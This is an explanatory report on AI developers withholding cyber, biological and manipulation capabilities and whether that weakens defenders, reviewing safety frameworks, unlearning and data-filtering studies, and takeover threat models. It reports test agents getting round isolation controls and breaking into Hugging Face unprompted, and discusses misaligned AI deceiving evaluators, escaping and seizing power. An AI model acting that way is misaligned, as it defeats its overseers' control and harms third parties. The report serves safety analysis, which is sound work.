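# Withholding dangerous capabilities from aligned AI and what it costs defenders

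## What is withheld from AI systems and why defence might suffer

*Withholding* means deliberately limiting what an AI system knows or can do, what it is willing to do, or who may use it. AI developers mostly withhold capabilities related to breaking into computer systems, biology that could help someone cause mass casualties, and manipulating people.

Developers withhold capabilities to prevent harm, but much of what they withhold is *dual-use*, meaning it can be used both to cause harm and for defence or other beneficial work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives two examples. A model that helps defenders find holes in software could also help an attacker exploit them, and a model that assists biological research could also help someone develop a pathogen.

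Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a server and asks an AI assistant to analyse it. The program is probably malware, software that steals, spies or destroys. The analyst needs to know how it got in, what it does and how to remove it. A good answer describes a working attack in some detail, so it would also help someone who wanted to improve the malware. A developer who blocks the answer for that person has to find a way to keep it available to the hospital.

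### Two reasons to withhold

The more familiar reason is misuse. Developers worry about *offensive capability*, skill at carrying out an attack such as breaking into a computer system or manipulating a person. They also worry about *hazardous knowledge*, information that would help someone cause large-scale harm, especially in biology. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

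In cybersecurity, the dangerous capability already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network. On this network, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in November 2026, obtained an encrypted version of the administrator's password in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of a report in The Guardian. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching it, so the test did not show whether the model could have gone unnoticed.

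The other reason for withholding capabilities is that developers may be uncertain whether a system is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users legitimately intend. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI admits that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what its models can reach and do during research. These restrictions are containment rather than withholding, but the same doubt supports both, because a system that turns out to have other aims can do less damage if it lacks the means. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility of removing a system's knowledge of its own training and circumstances, because a misaligned system could use that knowledge to deceive the people who evaluate it.

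The most extreme form of this worry is the *unaligned adversary*, an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests, rather than a person who misuses AI. None of the sources considered here documents a full case, though a partial one occurred in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) ran with reduced safeguards. The agents got round the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. This falls well short of a system with lasting hostile goals, but the agents' disregard for their limits could lead to a break-in only because they had offensive skill.

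Misuse and misalignment call for different measures. A filter between the model and the public is a reasonable protection against people with bad intentions, but it does little about a misaligned system inside its developer's network unless the developer runs the filter there too. Training such a system to refuse does even less, because refusal depends on the system's willingness, which is in doubt. Leaving the knowledge or skill out altogether looks like the surest protection against misalignment, but it also takes the most away from defenders.

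### Knowledge, skill, willingness and permission

Developers use five main methods to withhold dangerous capabilities. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen body of knowledge. Pretraining data filtering removes documents or sequences on a hazardous topic before training starts. Restricted release limits a model, or its least guarded version, to selected users.

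These methods take away different things. If the assistant lacks *knowledge* because its training data held too little about how such programs work, it gives the hospital's analyst a vague or wrong answer. *Skill* is the ability to use knowledge, which here means taking this particular program apart, choosing the right tools and keeping track of the findings over many steps. An assistant without skill might explain malware in general very well but make no progress on the file on the server.

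In biology, AI can give people information without making them competent in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based, biosecurity-relevant tasks as novices with only the internet. It also reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. The two studies measured different things with different models, and the paper warns against comparing such estimates directly.

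An assistant may also have the knowledge and skill but lack *willingness*. For example, it may decline to explain malware because the request resembles a request to write it. Or it may be willing but lack *permission*, because a classifier stops the exchange or the analyst's account does not include that kind of work.

A model's refusal and a block by an outside classifier can look identical to an analyst, but testers can tell them apart. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. With the outside classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. So for a while, nearly all the protection came from the outside safeguards rather than the model's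 own refusals, and a member of the public could not have seen this. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without the classifiers.

AISI's network test is a similar case of a model having skills that most customers cannot use. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. According to UNIAN, OpenAI said that the public version has stricter limits and that access to its cybersecurity functions requires separate verification.

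Willingness does not apply to every kind of AI. Models of DNA and proteins process biological sequences rather than requests in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues point out that these models have no representation of the user's intent and cannot refuse, so their developers have to limit knowledge and permission instead. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data.

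It also matters whether the system itself lacks the capability or only some of its users are denied it. If the assistant never acquired the knowledge, it can't help any user, or its developer. If only permission is missing, the system keeps the capability and somebody else may be using it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets approved security professionals analyse malware with fewer automated blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The company says its generally available models can still do tasks such as reviewing code, patching known issues, finding vulnerabilities in source code the user owns, and sorting security alerts. An approved hospital and an unapproved one could therefore give the same file to the same model and get different results.

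### What OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in late 2026

OpenAI ties its restrictions to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The upper levels are High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. GPT-6 Astra became the first model at that level in September 2026.

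For biology and chemistry, the *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of its own. A model reaches the second tier when it meaningfully helps people with only basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches the third when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

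Manipulation has no comparable threshold. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It now describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Anthropic restricts manipulation partly through rules for users, which do not reduce the model's ability to persuade. Its usage policy of 12 November 2026 prohibits deceptive campaigns, fake accounts that amplify a message, and building tools for influence operations, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*

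Anthropic also uses capability thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends which capabilities should call for stronger safeguards across the industry, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. The company uses classifiers to guard against biological weapons misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October the company had built an automated system to search for weaknesses in these classifiers, and that it compared the results with those of outside testers it rewards for finding such weaknesses.

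Since the start of October 2026, vetted users have gained access to restricted cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic widened its programme for verified defenders that month, and on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports.

The public has lost some AI help with cybersecurity. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to the system card as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default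 limits on riskier cyber requests and acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate vulnerability research. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks, so by its own account ordinary defenders get less help from a model that is better at attack.

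The thresholds may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new Preparedness Framework was coming, though OpenAI still applied the High and Critical levels to GPT-6.2 in November.

### Why the order of arrival matters

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It wants them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capability becomes widely available. A capability that a developer withholds from its own customers can still spread, for example through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. OpenAI warns that an unauthorised copy made this way can acquire advanced skills without the safeguards that governed their use in the original.

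That reasoning is mostly about human attackers. The worry about withholding extends it to unaligned AI systems. If careful developers build aligned systems first, and somebody later builds or loses control of an unaligned one, people might be too slow to protect themselves unaided. They would then depend on the aligned systems to foresee, detect and respond to attacks. Those systems would lack whatever capabilities their developers had withheld, and the adversary might not have the same gaps.

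At the hospital, the adversary would now have written the file on the server, and new versions might appear faster than any analyst could read them. If the assistant lacks only permission, its developer can grant it, provided the developer acts in time and can tell the hospital from an attacker. Making an unwilling assistant willing takes longer, though OpenAI made its correction after SecureBio's warning during an assessment that lasted less than three weeks. If the assistant lacks knowledge or skill, the developer would probably have to train it further while the attack was under way.

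Not all defence depends on such an assistant. After AISI's network test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, stop using outdated ones and rehearse their response to an attack, UNIAN reports. A hospital can do all of that without any offensive capability. A developer that supplies the missing skills also has to be right that its AI is aligned, because otherwise it has given those skills to an adversary. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company that wants to give defenders advanced AI.

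## The argument that withholding weakens defence, premise by premise

The case that withholding leaves people worse protected has four premises:

1. Withholding makes an AI system worse at some tasks.
2. Defenders need AI to do some of those tasks.
3. The attacker does not have the same gap.
4. Nothing else fills the gap in time.

If all four premises are true, withholding weakens defence, and a developer should weigh that against the harm that withholding prevents. The premises don't settle which is larger, because that also depends on how many attackers withholding stops. They can also hold for one task and fail for another. An assistant that refuses to analyse malware may leave a hospital much less able to defend itself, but the hospital is probably no worse off if the assistant knows nothing about making biological viruses more dangerous.

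### What would make each premise false

Removing a dangerous skill without weakening useful ones seems hard. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cybersecurity work. Withholding might still leave a system no worse at anything useful if the developer removes the skill precisely enough to preserve every neighbouring one. The developer might also only restrict the skill, which would keep it available for emergencies.

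Defenders might not need the withheld capability. A hospital can disconnect a server from the internet without help from anyone, human or AI, who could have broken into it. Most of the dispute is about how many defences are like this one.

The attacker might have the same gap if every developer able to build a dangerous system withheld the same capabilities, which would take unusual agreement. It could also have the gap if it began as a copy of the defenders' own system. Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of the training data and later loses control of the model. The escaped copy lacks that knowledge too, at least until it learns it somewhere else. If the developer had instead relied on a safeguard classifier, the escaped copy would run without it, and only the copies still serving customers would be limited. So the methods that remove the most capability from defenders also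 remove the most from an attacker that started as the same model, but they remove none from an attacker built by a less careful developer.

Finally, defenders might get the withheld capability from another source, such as a human expert, a narrow tool, or a less restricted version of the same model for vetted users. A human analyst can replace the hospital's assistant only if new malware arrives slowly enough for the analyst to keep up.

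### Copying the adversary's strategy

One hopeful view is that people with aligned AI could counter an unaligned adversary by doing whatever it does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) proposed, as an assumption for the sake of argument, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. Under this assumption, if people with aligned AI began with nine-tenths of the world's money and computing power, they could expect to keep roughly nine-tenths of the influence.

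The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player provably has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a utilitarian competing with an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they do with them at the end.

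To copy an adversary's strategy, the people on the aligned side, or their AI, have to notice what the adversary is doing, understand why it works, devise their own version and carry it out. If a developer has filtered out the relevant knowledge, the aligned system may not understand the strategy. If the developer has trained the system to refuse, it may understand the strategy but decline to use it.

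People don't have to copy an adversary exactly, which limits how much withholding weakens their defence. For example, an adversary might break into data centres to get computing power, but people can rent it, which takes no offensive capability. They still have to keep the adversary out of the machines they rent, and their AI may need to know how such break-ins work to do that.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to understand a complex strategy and so unable to copy it. Christiano replied that the AI that people deploy would learn from an even smarter one, and that its judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything unaligned AIs know on the subject. Withholding weakens this reply, because a developer who keeps a body of knowledge out of all its systems ensures that they know less than an unaligned AI might.

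Dai also suggested that the assumption works better as a goal for researchers to make true, and Christiano agreed that such a goal could use its own name. On that reading, each withheld capability leaves researchers a little further from the goal, though the developer at least knows which capability is missing.

The strategy-stealing assumption has a weakness even when nothing is withheld. The assumption is about gaining influence, but copying an attack often protects nobody. If an adversary releases a pathogen, releasing a second one doesn't help. Carlsmith's talk lists several more ways the assumption could fail. Agents with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals will. The winning strategy may involve suffering or tyranny that they would not accept. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, which their competitors don't have to do.

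So an aligned system with every skill would still refuse to use some strategies. It would not run a campaign of deception just because an adversary was running one. Withholding a skill weakens defence only where the system would have been willing to use it, or needed it to understand what the adversary was doing.

### Why aligned systems might lose anyway

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that the two sides would be evenly matched. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. An AI-generated abstract of the post gives four reasons why powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios:

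- Attack and defence may not be equally easy.
- People may not trust the good systems.
- The good systems may be short of resources.
- Somebody has to prevent bad AGIs from arising in the first place.

Withholding capabilities is one way to act on distrust of an AI, but nobody can impose it on a system that is already out of control. This supports the premise that the attacker does not have the gap in capabilities that withholding creates in the defender.

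But the same reasoning weakens the case for closing the gap. A shortage of resources, for example, would hamper a good system even if it had every offensive skill. Withholding a capability harms the defence only to the extent that the defence would have gone better with it, so it does no harm if the defenders would lose either way.

According to the abstract, Byrnes also thinks that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve the problem. The remaining options are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these.

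Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a broader argument about weak AI in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI, of which MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition. He argues that a developer can make an AI safe by making it weak, but that such an AI is safe only in the way a sponge is, and does nothing to stop a less careful developer from building a lethal system six months later. He concludes that somebody has to put a powerful AI to a "pivotal use" (the original list called it a pivotal act), a single large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

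Yudkowsky uses the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to show how much power it would take to stop every other developer. He doesn't advocate this, and he calls it a mild overestimate of what the task requires. He claims that no use of AI is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop everyone else. People can't stop the other developers by themselves today, so they would be relying on a system that can do things they couldn't work out how to do.

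He also doubts that anyone can control a system's skills precisely enough to leave out the dangerous ones. He says any method that lets an AI drive red cars will also let it drive blue cars. This suggests that a dangerous skill a developer tries to withhold may come back through related useful skills, or that the developer may have to remove those skills too.

Only part of this argument applies to withholding. Yudkowsky is writing about systems that are weak in general, but a developer who filters virology out of the training data can still end up with a model that is excellent at mathematics and programming, and the missing virology would not matter for many defensive jobs. His pivotal use is also a way of stopping other people's projects, which is closer to attack than to protection. It almost certainly requires offensive capability, which defenders may not need for a job like keeping a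 hospital running.

Yudkowsky is not asking developers to provide these skills either. He compares an AI powerful enough for a pivotal use to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents a meltdown. He does not expect current techniques to make such a system safe.

### Defence that does not mirror offence

People can often protect themselves against attacks that none of them could carry out. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, bases a programme called d/acc on this idea. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. The programme aims to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. His essay *d/acc* (2025) describes work on biological, physical, cyber and information defence, and on neurotechnology.

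Buterin would rely on formal verification, sandboxing and secure hardware to defend against an AI that tries to take over computers, according to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and a sound proof holds even if the attacker is superhuman. Sandboxing means running a program where it can't reach the rest of the machine.

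Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* adds the labour of AI systems themselves. If AI could formally verify enough of the world's code, he thinks, it might radically improve security everywhere. AI could also watch for rogue systems, detect attempts at manipulation, and speed up the development of diagnostics and vaccines. Ordinary commerce helps a little too, because a rogue AI will find it harder to get rich if other AIs have already taken the easy profits. Few of these jobs obviously require the ability to carry out an attack, but his list also includes offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous AI projects, which do require it.

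Carlsmith also suggests a way out of Yudkowsky's dilemma. He thinks that looking for one decisive act is misleading, because many small improvements by different people and systems could add up to enough protection. He hopes for a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

Withholding could make that stage longer. If developers leave out the skills a system would need to overpower people, they may be able to let it become much better at everything else before it is dangerous. Withholding would then help defence, at least when the defensive work doesn't use the missing skills. Carlsmith's diagrams don't show this possibility because they put capability on a single scale. One commenter called that an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith replied that he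 had chosen simplicity deliberately. The simplification matters here because withholding is meant to make a system strong in some skills and weak in others.

Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot exists. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it is useful enough for defence, or developers might pass through the stage too quickly to benefit. He also worries that the skills needed for safety work will arrive much later than the skills needed to automate AI research. Any of these would make it more likely that nothing fills the defenders' gap in time. (In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith states that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.)

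*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that safety is mainly a matter of inventing defensive technologies faster. The essay accepts that cheaper and better defences do some good, but argues that people misunderstand the balance between attack and defence and so overestimate how easily new technology can shift it.

How well defenders can prepare depends largely on how strange the attack is. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that designs microscopic machines unlike anything humans have built, and nobody can prepare much of a defence against those. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* considers a world where an AGI's weapons would look familiar to a present-day engineer and it could manipulate people no better than the most skilled con artist. The essay still describes that world as dangerous, but defenders there could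 learn a great deal in advance from past human attacks.

There is some reason to expect the first AI adversaries to be less formidable than the one Yudkowsky describes. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, an AI that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success now to certain defeat later. Another might overestimate its own abilities. Ordinary hardening has a much better chance against systems like these than against Yudkowsky's.

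### A lock and a wall

Suppose a lock can be improved only by someone who can pick it. After a burglary, the manufacturer, who can't pick it, examines the lock, finds no damage and doesn't know what to change. A locksmith who can pick it finds the flaw, suggests a new design, and then tries to pick the new lock to see whether the change worked.

Suppose an AI designs the locks and its developer has withheld lock-picking from it. The AI's designs get worse, and by assumption the manufacturer needs the missing skill. Burglars can still practise on any lock they can buy. Three premises therefore hold, and the fourth depends on whether the manufacturer can find a human locksmith before the next burglary. Withholding does little harm in a town with one burglar and ten locksmiths, but the harm could be enormous if the burglar were an AI that could open every lock of that model on the same night.

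Designing a wall that stops anyone, by contrast, takes no skill in attack. The mason needs to know about foundations and the strength of stone, but need never have climbed a wall or taken part in a siege. So an AI without that skill can design the wall as well as any other AI. The premise that the townspeople need the skill is false here, so withholding it does not weaken their defence, even if the besiegers have every skill the AI lacks and no expert anywhere could supply it.

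Most real defences block some attacks without anyone having to think of them first, but depend on defenders anticipating others. Formal verification, for example, proves only that a program meets its specification. If the specification leaves out what an intruder could learn from how long the program takes to reply, the proof doesn't cover that weakness, and somebody has to think of it before an attacker does. People who know how to attack are more likely to think of it.

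Disconnecting the hospital server also keeps attackers out, until a staff member plugs in an infected drive. The hospital then depends on someone noticing the attack, and its AI assistant may never have learned how to recognise one.

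## Whether a system can recognise attacks it could not carry out

A doctor can diagnose measles without knowing how to make a virus. If AI systems are similar, a developer could withhold the ability to produce attacks without weakening the ability to recognise them. *Recognising* an attack means telling from evidence, such as a file, a message or a record of network traffic, that somebody is attacking or preparing to, and roughly how. *Producing* an attack means devising one that works, or writing instructions that somebody else could follow.

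A system may need to know how attacks work both to recognise them and to carry them out. If so, a developer who removes that knowledge to prevent attacks also makes the system worse at recognising them. Keeping the knowledge and blocking only its use in attacks may do much less damage. Few experiments have tested this, and most of them use abusive language or exam questions rather than attacks.

### Anticipating, detecting, repairing and responding

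A defender's four jobs are to anticipate what an attacker might do, detect an attack, repair the weakness it used, and respond to limit the damage.

Anticipating an attack is the defensive task closest to producing one. A hospital IT manager who asks how somebody might break in is asking the same question as an intruder. The manager can answer part of it from general knowledge, since old machines and reused passwords are weak points everywhere. But to learn whether an untried route would work, somebody usually has to work out the attack. The clearest example is searching for unknown flaws in software.

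The hospital's assistant needs to tell a malicious program from an ordinary update, but nobody asks it to write either. It is uncertain whether a system can learn to tell them apart without also learning most of what it would need to write the malicious one.

If defenders kept a copy of the malicious program, they can test a repair by running the program against the repaired server on an isolated network and seeing whether it still gets in. They don't need to know how to build such a program, because the attacker has already built this one. But a repair that stops this copy may fail against a slightly altered one, and a defender who can write the altered version has a chance of finding that out before an attacker does.

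Responding to an attack mostly means disconnecting machines, locking accounts, restoring backups and warning people, none of which requires the ability to attack. It is harder while the intruder is still inside and changing tactics, because defenders then have to guess the intruder's next move.

### What models learn from toxic text

The most direct measurements of whether a model can recognise material withheld from its training come from work on abusive language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models, small even then, on versions of the same web text with different amounts of toxic material removed. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored each document from 0 to 1 for content such as insults, threats and profanity, and the researchers deleted every document above a chosen score. They then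 gave every model the same further training on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and tested how well each model told the two apart. Any systematic difference between the models therefore came from the original training data.

The strictest filter deleted 39% of the text. By the study's combined measures, the resulting model produced 52.1% less toxic text than a model trained on the unfiltered text, but was 5.2% worse at identifying toxicity, even after training on the labelled examples.

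Scores fell unevenly, by only 0.9 and 1.8 points on two of the four identification tests but by 6.9 and 8.6 points on the two from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. This would fit the idea that a model with little exposure to hate speech recognises plain cases but misses disguised ones. However, Toxigen, the test with the smallest loss, complicates that explanation because it also contains implicit hate speech that is hard to spot.

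Losing so much text probably isn't the main reason the model got worse, since a different filter removed 54% of the text for low quality and improved identification by 1.8%. Milder toxicity filtering, which deleted 14% of the text, cut toxic output by 23.8% and made identification only 1.6% worse. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off, at least for toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and mixed in posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the training data. Their models, which had about 1 billion parameters, got steadily better at identifying toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose.

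The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes on the model with the most 4chan data were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The model with the most 4chan data also had more components that were very good at separating toxic from harmless text.

The toxic data had a larger effect on how easily the researchers could control the model afterwards. Before any correction, a model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then steered both models, shifting their internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score to about 36 and the 4chan model's to about 16, with almost no loss of general language ability. Strong steering lowered the scores to about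 20 and 3, but it harmed the 4chan model's language ability more than the clean model's. The 4chan model's advantage shrank when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%.

Li and colleagues think a model trained on few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so steering it disturbs those too. With more examples, the concept becomes easier to isolate. They trained a toy network that behaved this way, but leave open whether the result extends beyond toxicity.

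Barez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to security. They argue that removing dual-use knowledge "can create blind spots" in a model's safety mechanisms. For example, a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new contexts. They did not test this claim but cite the study by Longpre and colleagues for it.

Toxicity is a distant proxy for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A reader can usually tell whether a sentence is abusive by reading it, but a program's malicious purpose may show only when it runs. Understanding how things work probably matters more for detecting attacks than for detecting insults, so the toxicity results could understate how much filtering weakens detection. They could also overstate it if defenders can detect attacks with tools that don't depend on a language model.

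### Refusing hazardous biology but not virology

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, brought the question closer to biology. Their method, Token Inoculation, teaches a model the hazardous answers it must not give. They first continue the model's training on biology documents, with a marker before each sentence that a scoring rule rates as hazardous. They then train it on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before each answer, and on 500 of those questions with a refusal and no marker. The developer does not use the marker when serving the public, so the model refuses by default.

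The researchers compared this with plain refusal training, which used the same refusals without the marked answers, and with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of hazardous text. They tested the results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They used virology and other subjects from MMLU, a general exam for language models, to measure how much harmless expertise survived.

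The main model, with 14 billion parameters, originally answered 79.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Token Inoculation reduced this to 17.9%, RMU to 22.9% and plain refusal training to 1.9%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. But plain refusal training also made the model refuse 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation. It lowered the model's average on the MMLU subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%, while the average was 74.2% after Token Inoculation and 72.7% after RMU.

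The researchers then took away the answer options, so that the models had to write their own answers, and had other AI models judge the results. The figures are percentages of questions, from one run of each method:

| | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: answered wrongly | Hazardous: response contained actionable detail | Virology: answered correctly | Virology: refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
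| Unmodified model | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

The model unlearned with RMU almost never refused hazardous questions, but its answers were nearly always wrong. Wrong answers can still be harmful. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most dangerous, 38.7% of its responses contained actionable detail, compared with 8.5% with Token Inoculation. For defenders, wrong answers are also worse than refusals in one respect, because a doctor may act on a confident wrong answer but would know to ask somebody else if the model refused.

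This doesn't show that unlearning destroyed the model's ability to recognise hazardous questions, because the unmodified model hardly ever refused them either and nobody had trained the RMU version to do so. Plain refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why the resulting model refused so many virology questions. Unlike Token Inoculation, plain refusal training gave the model no practice at predicting the answers it had to withhold.

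To test whether the knowledge itself matters, Lee and colleagues varied how much of it a model kept. They trained 25 copies from the same starting point, giving each a set of marked questions in which between 30% and 100% of the answers were correct. They then measured each copy's accuracy on hazardous questions with the marker present, along with its refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (share of benign questions refused ÷ share of hazardous questions refused)

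A model scores 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses hazardous and benign questions equally often. With virology as the benign subject, Token Inoculation scores about 0.66 and plain refusal training about 0.49, calculated from the figures in the table.

Copies that had kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.54 across 24 runs (p < 0.01). A repeat with longer written answers gave 0.68 across 15 runs.

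This evidence gives moderate support but has some weaknesses. The researchers randomised the share of correct answers rather than each copy's final accuracy, and copies trained on the same share could differ in accuracy for other reasons. In the repeat, the correlation with the assigned share was lower, at 0.52. They excluded one of the 25 runs under a rule based on refusal rates, which are also used to calculate the selectivity score. Perhaps most important, the copies with the least knowledge had learned wrong answers, and a model that had never been trained on the subject because its data was filtered might behave differently.

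The researchers were also testing their own method, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It had the best combined score for safety and usefulness of the methods they compared on all five models, but the margin varied a lot. On the main model it scored 0.831 against 0.421 for plain refusal training, whose results differed widely from run to run. On Phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.794 against 0.761. The method also did well in cybersecurity, where the researchers added training on harmless security questions because ordinary security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind.

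### Whether refusal needs exposure

Lee and colleagues cite three earlier studies for the claim that models need exposure to hazardous content to refuse precisely. Two of them, by Longpre and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, dealt with toxicity rather than hazardous science. The third, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), describes rewriting harmful documents so that they explain the harm, rather than deleting them and losing the historical and scientific facts they contain. Most of the biological evidence for the claim therefore comes from Lee and colleagues themselves.

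Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that models trained on data with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and word fragments rather than whole documents. Their models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest filtered ones did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

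The two results may be compatible. A model needs very little medical knowledge to recognise a medical question. Telling a hazardous virology question from a harmless one is harder, because both use the same vocabulary and concepts. Filtering might therefore leave a model able to recognise a dangerous subject but unable to tell harmful cases from harmless ones within it. A hospital's assistant needs to make that distinction, since a program that encrypts files could be ransomware or a backup tool.

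### Losing production and keeping recognition

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, separated production from recognition more directly. They looked for individual parameters that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Their main experiments used models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters made the models much less able to produce harmful answers, even under techniques that normally get past refusals. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks.

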